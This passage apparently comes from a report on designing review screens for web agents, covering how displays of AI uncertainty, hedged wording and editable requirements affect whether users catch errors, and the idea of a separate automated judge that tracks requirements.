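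A screen could also replace the plain tick with an estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. The yellow question mark is already a simple version of this, but it appears only when the agent's record doesn't show whether a requirement was met.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested with 192 people three more detailed ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong, and could search the web or follow links. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each part of the reasoning, or shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

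Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for the whole answer or its parts made people less confident in their own answers without making them agree with the AI more. This could reduce false confidence, but people who saw scores for each part of the reasoning also searched the web and followed links less. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were hard.

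The scores for parts of the reasoning are the most relevant, because a checklist with a percentage beside each requirement would look similar. If people relied on the percentages instead of opening the website, the new screen would be less useful. The percentages could also be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that models often remain overconfident when their answers are wrong.

The wording of an AI's answers may also affect whether people catch errors. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes results in which hedged wording lowered people's confidence and acceptance without making them more accurate. People who become slightly more doubtful of every answer will reject some right answers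 as well as some wrong ones.

Explaining the AI's uncertainty may not help either. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explanations of its uncertainty or its verdict did not change their confidence. If a web agent is certain of a wrong price, its user will probably be more confident that the price is right.

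### Letting people change the requirements

Three participants in the controlled study wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. Three disagreed with assumptions on the screen and would have changed them for their own purposes. In the aquarium task, a user could replace "not Washington residents" with "Washington residents", and the agent would look up the price for residents.

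The evidence that editing helps comes from a data analysis study cited in *AI Watchdog*, in which people were better able to check and steer an AI's work when it was divided into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. Participants in the controlled study asked for this feature but didn't have it, so that study didn't test whether it helps.

Editing works best for choices that the screen already displays. Users would have to realise that a tick was false before they could correct it, and editing can't reveal an assumption missing from the list. When a task had few or no assumptions, two participants worried that the overview had left something out.

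Users could get more from adding requirements before the run. Someone asking about Apple's board could require the agent to list every director with the post they held on joining. The answer would then have to include Wanda Austin and Ronald Sugar, or their absence would be much easier to notice. This relies on the user foreseeing how the answer might go wrong, but people often don't know what they want until they see a result.

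Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that a separate automated judge could track the requirements during the run. This would improve on ticks that repeat the agent's own record, provided the judge examined the pages itself. If it read only the agent's account, it could approve the same mistakes, and users might trust its ticks even more because they came from a separate judge.
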